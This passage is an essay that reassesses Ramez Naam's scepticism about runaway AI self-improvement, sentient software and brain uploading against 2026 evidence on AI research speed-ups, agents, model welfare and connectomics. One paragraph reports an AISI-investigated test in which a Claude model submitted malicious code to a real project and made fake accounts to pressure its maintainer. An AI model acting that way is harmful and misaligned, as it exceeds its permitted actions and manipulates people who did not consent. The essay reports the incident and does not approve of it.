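3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months, the speed-up needed just to keep the new pace might be around ten.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelve, which fits. But the square root in the second step is an assumption about the bottleneck, and Anthropic made a much less favourable one in April. At that time, employees answering an informal poll put their speed-up from Mythos Preview at about four, and the company estimated that doubling overall progress would take a speed-up roughly ten times larger, or about forty. The square-root assumption requires a speed-up of only about ten, and the difference reflects the dispute over experiments.

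Cotra's third step is Naam's premise that each advance is harder than the last. People who accept that premise can still expect a dramatic acceleration, because the number and quality of AI workers may grow faster than the difficulty.

If the pace of progress doubled and stayed there, a decade of progress would take five years, which is far from a hard takeoff. Fitting even one year's progress into two weeks would require a 26-fold speed-up. A runaway requires the speed-up itself to keep growing, as in Vinge's ever-shorter intervals.

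In the subtitle of her essay, Cotra warns that a "naive extrapolation" of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) also puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away on a naive extrapolation. He reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. A year is longer than the minutes to weeks of a hard takeoff, but it would give anyone who had planned for decades far less time than they expected.

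One year of faster progress cannot establish that r is above 1. Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout, and people were still doing part of the research. While AI takes over a rising share of the work, progress can accelerate even if r is below 1, but the acceleration fades once there is little work left to hand over. Ord describes another possibility, in which growth outpaces every exponential but never reaches infinity at a finite date. These paths would be very hard to tell apart using only a few early data points.

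### Naam's position in 2026

Naam still thinks runaway self-improvement is unlikely, but he now argues mainly from the cost of computing power and data rather than by analogy with chemistry. He gave his views in *Contrarian Views on the State of AI* (2026), a talk at a Foresight Institute gathering in Puerto Rico. In a written version, *Common AI Narratives are Wrong (Video and Part 1)*, he sees "no obvious wall" ahead, only rising difficulty that cleverer and better-funded efforts keep overcoming. He expects superintelligence to need algorithmic breakthroughs as well as scale. According to the description of a Tech Overflow Podcast episode, *AI Is Already Better Than You Think with Ramez Naam*, he also doubts that AGI is close and discusses what genuine self-improvement would require.

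In the outline of his other March talk, Naam says that a runaway requires each iteration to gain more intelligence than it puts in, and that "we see no evidence of that". He summarizes the obstacle as "Intelligence ≈ log(compute)", meaning that exponentially more computing power brings only linear gains. This is a fair description of scaling, but it does not settle whether software can run away, because it does not measure how quickly AI researchers can find algorithms that get more from the same computers. If they doubled algorithmic efficiency at ever-shorter intervals, intelligence would accelerate even on Naam's logarithmic scale.

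Naam also points out that the top place on AI benchmarks changed hands 14 times in a year among four companies, and that none had shown it could turn a lead into faster progress. This is good evidence that no company's AI has already pulled far ahead of the rest, but weaker evidence against self-improvement in general, since rivals with similar tools could all speed up together and keep overtaking one another.

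When Anthropic reported its jump in April, Naam used Claude to convert the company's scores to the public scale and got a less impressive result, although at least one older score on the resulting graph did not match the published figure. He gave his talks at least seven months before METR's assessment, so he had less information when he said there was "no evidence" than is available now. He had introduced his opinions as "subject to change in the face of evidence and data".

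## Building a mind in software or copying one from a brain

Even without a runaway, Naam expected digital minds to take a long time to arrive. He considered both designing one as software and copying a human brain into a computer.

### Three obstacles to a sentient AI

Naam gave three reasons not to expect sentient software soon:

1. Nobody knows how to build it. Decades of AI theories had led to nothing that resembled sentience.
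2. Nobody has an incentive to. It would take a research project of unknown length and cost, perhaps lasting decades, and sentience would bring no advantage to the companies that paid for it.
3. It would raise ethical problems. Switching off a sentient AI might be murder, and it might ask for privacy or the vote. Investors and universities would not want to deal with such questions.

He illustrated the lack of incentive with a self-driving car that has its own opinions and might ask for a raise or refuse to go where its owner wants. But the owner would object to the car having a will of its own, whether or not it was sentient. A car could refuse without having any experiences, or have experiences and still drive wherever it was told.

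General reasoning is a third property, and Naam sometimes argued about that instead. When he and Dvorsky discussed smarter-than-human machines in their 2014 debate, Naam said that most AI work had nothing to do with building minds capable of general reasoning. In the summary he added to the post in 2015, he went further and said that "very little strong AI work" was happening. "Strong AI" can mean a conscious machine or one with general, human-level ability. Naam had argued only that nobody wants a sentient toaster, which is no reason to think that nobody was trying to build general intelligence.

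### Who had an incentive

Hertling replied that "there's no lack of incentive", and cited billions of dollars going into general AI. His two big examples, the US BRAIN project and Europe's Human Brain Project, were mainly neuroscience programmes, so they are poor evidence of investment in general AI. He was more convincing about demand. When he asked a conference audience who would like to be friends with Data, the android in *Star Trek*, more than half raised their hands. He thought lonely elderly people might want an AI companion, and that others might prefer an artificial psychologist because it would be cheap and discreet.

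Hertling also pointed out that customers want products that take initiative. A self-driving car should look for a faster route without being asked, and a customer service agent has to please the customer while controlling costs. He concluded that these products need "something like opinions and sentience", which conflates the same properties that Naam did. The products in his examples need goals and some flexibility in pursuing them, but not experiences.

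Naam repeated the example of the opinionated car in May 2015 in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?*, a guest post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had recently warned about AI. Naam noted that none of them was an AI researcher, and he quoted four people who were. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy". Michael Littman of Brown University called fears of computers suddenly waking up unrealistic. Yann LeCun of Facebook said that most people who worried about an AI removing its own safeguards were not AI researchers. Andrew Ng of Baidu said that most people he talked to did not think the field was on a path to sentience.

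The blogger Scott Alexander accused Naam of cherry-picking and published his own list in the Slate Star Codex post *AI Researchers On AI Risk*. It included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard one on reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Sutton saw a significant chance of human-level AI within the lifetimes of his audience. Alexander's list was also selective, because he included only researchers who had made strong statements about a near-term Singularity or extreme risk. Neither list shows what a typical researcher thought, and Müller and Bostrom's survey is better evidence of that.

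Alexander thought the two camps mostly agreed. Both said human-level AI was a long way off, that nobody should ban AI research, and that a few bright people should start work on the risks. They differed over how soon to prepare. He objected most strongly to the claim that smart computers won't create their own goals, which he considered exactly the point in dispute.

Shane Legg, one of the people on Alexander's list, had written his dissertation on machine superintelligence and expected human-level AI in the mid-2020s. He and his DeepMind co-founders openly wanted to build general intelligence. Google bought DeepMind for about $500 million only weeks before Naam's original post, and the founders made it a condition of the sale that Google set up an ethics board for AI. Naam could fairly have said that DeepMind was still a tiny part of the AI industry, but the sale undermines his explanation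 that nobody had a reason to try.

OpenAI followed in December 2015, seven months after Naam updated his post, with $1 billion in pledges from Musk and others. Its 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition includes autonomy and general ability because they are worth money, which is the incentive Naam missed. It does not mention sentience.

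Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. Much of this money pays for running existing products, and none of it is evidence that anyone wants a sentient machine. Naam may still be right about that, but the claim about strong AI in his 2015 summary has not held up.

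### General reasoning

Hertling compared AI in 2014 with aviation before the Wright brothers, when people had built gliders for decades but lacked an engine. He added that evolution had produced sentience without any theory of it. Naam hoped Ben Goertzel's approach would work, but engineers instead achieved general reasoning by training very large neural networks, mostly on text, and did so without a theory of sentience.

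In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). Alpöge guided the approach but said Claude far outpaced him near the end. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

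AI models are less reliable at things people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) contains 544 such questions, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of each question, the average fell to 86%. Most of the mistakes came from misreading images. A system with these results still reasons worse than a person at some things, but it has gone far beyond the narrow programs Naam surveyed.

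Naam wrote that people once imagined a machine would need to be sentient to play chess or prove theorems, and that this turned out to be wrong. If Claude has no experiences, the Riemann proof is the best example yet of his point that a machine can be capable without being sentient. In that case, the obstacles to building a sentient machine were never obstacles to building a very capable one.

### The secretary that is "all artifice"

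The AI secretary that Naam expected people to want closely resembles the personal agents that companies sold in 2026. OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through the user's connected accounts, and can do so unprompted, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Meta's rival agent, Muse, within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026).

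Naam was right about the demand, but less right that customers wouldn't want software with anything like a will. These agents are useful because they choose their own steps towards a goal, which is the initiative Hertling described. Companies also train their assistants to refuse some requests, and customers still buy them.

Developers can also end up with behaviour they did not intend. The UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes a July 2026 test in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The effect on the maintainer was the same whether or not the model felt anything. Naam's argument about incentives explains why no company would want to sell such behaviour, but it gives no reason to expect that companies can prevent it.

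### Ethics and the question of sentience

Naam predicted that ethical questions would slow research on sentient AI "tremendously". Anthropic now has policies that address some of those questions. It started a research programme on model welfare in April 2025, and that August it gave two Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations. In November 2025 it promised that, for as long as the company exists, it would keep the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of every model it had released to the public. It also promised to interview models about their preferences before retiring them. Naam had asked whether turning off a sentient AI would be murder. Keeping the weights avoids part of that question, because Anthropic could start a retired model again.

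None of this has visibly slowed Anthropic, whose progress has since sped up. But Naam was predicting what would happen if an AI "truly is sentient", and no leading laboratory says it has built one. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's consumer AI business, argues in *We must build AI for people; not to be a person* (2025) that companies should avoid building AI that even appears conscious, because people will start campaigning for the rights of machines. This is close to Naam's view that we will probably prefer artifice to real sentience, but Naam saw a market for AI that seems sentient, which Suleyman considers dangerous.

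Researchers disagree about whether any current model is sentient. Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, checked AI systems for features that scientific theories associate with consciousness. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of the time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. Their method assumes that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. Seth (2025) doubts this in *Conscious Artificial Intelligence and Biological Naturalism*, and suggests that consciousness may depend on being alive. Naam's case for uploading depends on the first view, which he endorsed when he wrote that "mind can be done in other substrates".

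### The computer for an upload

Copying a brain avoids the need to understand minds first. Naam thought it possible in principle and began with the hardware. An IBM supercomputer with 147,456 processors had simulated 1.6 billion neurons and almost 9 trillion synapses (the connections between neurons), roughly the scale of a cat's brain. It took 600 seconds to simulate one second of activity. Naam assumed that computers become 100 times faster every ten years, and concluded that a machine able to simulate a human brain in real time would be on the market by about 2035–2040.

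He did not show the calculation, but it is easy to reconstruct. He said the human brain has a hundred billion neurons, about 60 times as many as the simulation, and well over a hundred trillion synapses, at least 11 times as many. To simulate a whole brain and also eliminate the 600-fold delay, the computer would have to be about 7,000 to 38,000 times as powerful. At the rate of progress Naam assumed, that would take 19 to 23 years. Counting from 2013, when he published the essay, gives 2032–2036, and his own range was slightly more cautious.

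Naam called the simulation part of IBM's "Blue Brain" project, but it came from a different one. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) attributes it to Dharmendra Modha's team at IBM, which was working on SyNAPSE, a programme for DARPA, the US military's research agency. Modha's announcement gives the same number of processors as Naam does. Blue Brain, which ran on an IBM machine, was Henry Markram's project at a Swiss university. Markram wrote an open letter calling Modha's work a hoax. Modha repeatedly told journalists that he had made a cat-scale simulation, not a cat brain.

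The mix-up doesn't affect Naam's arithmetic, but it does affect his complaint that Blue Brain's neurons were too simple, because he was describing Modha's neurons. Markram was trying to build a much more detailed model based on the biology.

Naam's hardware estimate looks reasonable so far. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a web summary by Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, says a human-scale simulation needs about 10 exaflops (ten billion billion calculations a second) and one to three million gigabytes of memory. Europe's JUPITER supercomputer runs at about one exaflop. According to Future Timeline (2026), the developers of a faster simulation method think JUPITER could handle 20 billion neurons, about as many as in the human cerebral cortex, although this is a projection. Memory and the speed of communication between processors now limit simulations more than arithmetic does.

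A team at Fudan University in China has simulated as many neurons as a human brain contains, using 14,012 graphics chips. *Human brain scale simulation digital twin brain*, a City-Data forum post, summarizes the team's 2023 paper. Dueweke (2025), writing for the Allen Institute, a research organization in Seattle, describes a 2025 simulation of a whole mouse cortex on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. Each second of activity took up to 32 seconds to simulate, according to *Fugaku supercomputer powers detailed mouse brain simulation*. Modha's simulation took 600 seconds for each second of activity, but the Fugaku simulation had about 160 times fewer neurons because it modeled each one in far more detail.

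| Project | Type | Year | Neurons | Synapses | Neurons in a human brain for each one here |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modha's cat-scale model | Simulation | 2009 | 1.6 billion | almost 9 trillion | 54 |
| Fudan University | Simulation | 2023 | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 1 |
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | Simulation | 2025 | almost 10 million | 26 billion | 8,600 |
| Female fruit fly brain | Map | 2024 | 139,255 | over 50 million | 620,000 |
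| Cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | Map | 2025 | about 120,000 | 523 million | 720,000 |
| Male fruit fly brain and nerve cord | Map | 2026 | 166,700 | 125 million | 520,000 |

The simulations are much larger than the maps because they don't use the wiring of any real individual. The Fudan team based its connections on brain scans, which cannot show single synapses. Nobody has a complete map of a mouse's cortex, so the Fugaku team also had to infer much of the wiring.

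### Scanning the brain

Naam wrote that the best scanners for living brains could not show anything smaller than a group of about 10,000 neurons. To see single synapses, his friend Kenneth Hayworth replaced the blood in a piece of brain with plastic, cut the tissue into slices 30 nanometres thick and photographed them with an electron microscope. This process is "guaranteed to be fatal" if done to a whole brain.

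Mapping at this resolution is still inherently destructive, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), and every map in the table comes from a dead animal. The female fly's connectome, which FlyWire published in October 2024, was the first of a whole adult fly brain. The male's followed in September 2026, with the nerve cord included, and Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. The mouse sample, from the MICrONS project, has nearly as many neurons as the female fly's brain and about ten times as many synapses, but it is only about 0.2% of a mouse brain. The largest human sample, like the mouse sample, is about a cubic millimetre, and people had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons by the time of the 2025 report.

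The software that traces neurons through the images makes mistakes, so people have to check its work, which is slow. The male fly connectome took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system*. At the same rate per neuron, a human brain would take more than 20 million years of work.

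The cost is falling quickly, though. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that proofreading a whole mouse brain would cost $7–21 billion, compared with $200–300 million for imaging it. Zanichelli and colleagues report that better AI has since brought the two costs close together for samples of about a cubic millimetre. They estimate that the full cost of mapping fell from $16,500 per neuron for the first worm connectome to about $100 in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Mapping a human brain would still cost $8.6 trillion at $100 per neuron. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, the field might reach $1 per neuron by 2030, which would reduce the total to $86 billion.

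### How much detail is enough

Even a perfect wiring diagram might not be enough to simulate a brain. Naam asked whether a simulation could respond to an antidepressant, since many drugs work by binding to receptors on neurons, and the simulated neurons he knew of had none. He also mentioned glial cells, which support neurons and seem to play a part in thinking, and electric fields through which neurons affect each other without a synapse. An amoeba can hunt and remember where it found food, so he suspected that a neuron, which is larger and more complex, does more than add up its inputs and fire. He acknowledged that these details might not matter, since engineers can simulate a bridge without simulating its molecules.

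Zanichelli and colleagues still list glial cells and neuromodulators (chemicals that change how whole circuits behave) among the unresolved questions. Most models leave neuromodulators out. Electron microscope images also show little about which receptors a synapse has or how strong it is, so the scan that destroys the brain may not record everything a copy needs. Recording the brain's activity beforehand would help, but nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once, even in a worm with about 300 neurons.

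Research on flies somewhat supports the comparison with bridges. In 2009 IEEE Spectrum noted that nobody had simulated even a fruit fly reacting to a drink of sugar water. Models with very simple neurons, built from the fly connectome, have since predicted how feeding and grooming circuits respond. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected such a model to a simulated body, which walked and groomed itself. But *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) explains that this fly cannot form memories, because the connections between its neurons never change. A human upload with the same defect would have a severe version of the "mental deficit" that Naam feared in early uploads.

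Lifelike movement is weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. In Tuthill's *The digital sphinx* (2026), a team at the University of Washington connected the wiring of a worm's nervous system to the simulated body of a fly. They trained an artificial neural network to translate signals from the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. This training made the fly walk very realistically, even though worms have no legs and the combination has no biological meaning. The problem would be worse for a human upload, because a system could learn to talk like the dead person without reproducing how that person thought.

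Researchers in the field expect to copy small brains fairly soon. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* forecasts complete emulations of a fruit fly and a zebrafish larva in three to eight years, and of a human in "a few decades". *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* says the main barrier is a lack of good experimental data, rather than hardware or algorithms. These forecasts come from people who want the work funded, and one of the 2025 report's authors owns shares in Eon. Even so, the forecasts put a human upload well after the computer that Naam expected by 2040.

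A Stanford project announced in November 2026 plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether the project is feasible or useful. The twin would not necessarily be a step towards uploading. Zanichelli and colleagues call a model an "emulation" only if it behaves like the original for the same internal reasons, and a "simulation" if it only matches the original's outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, the model would probably make up a memory, whereas an emulation would either remember the event or report that it could not.
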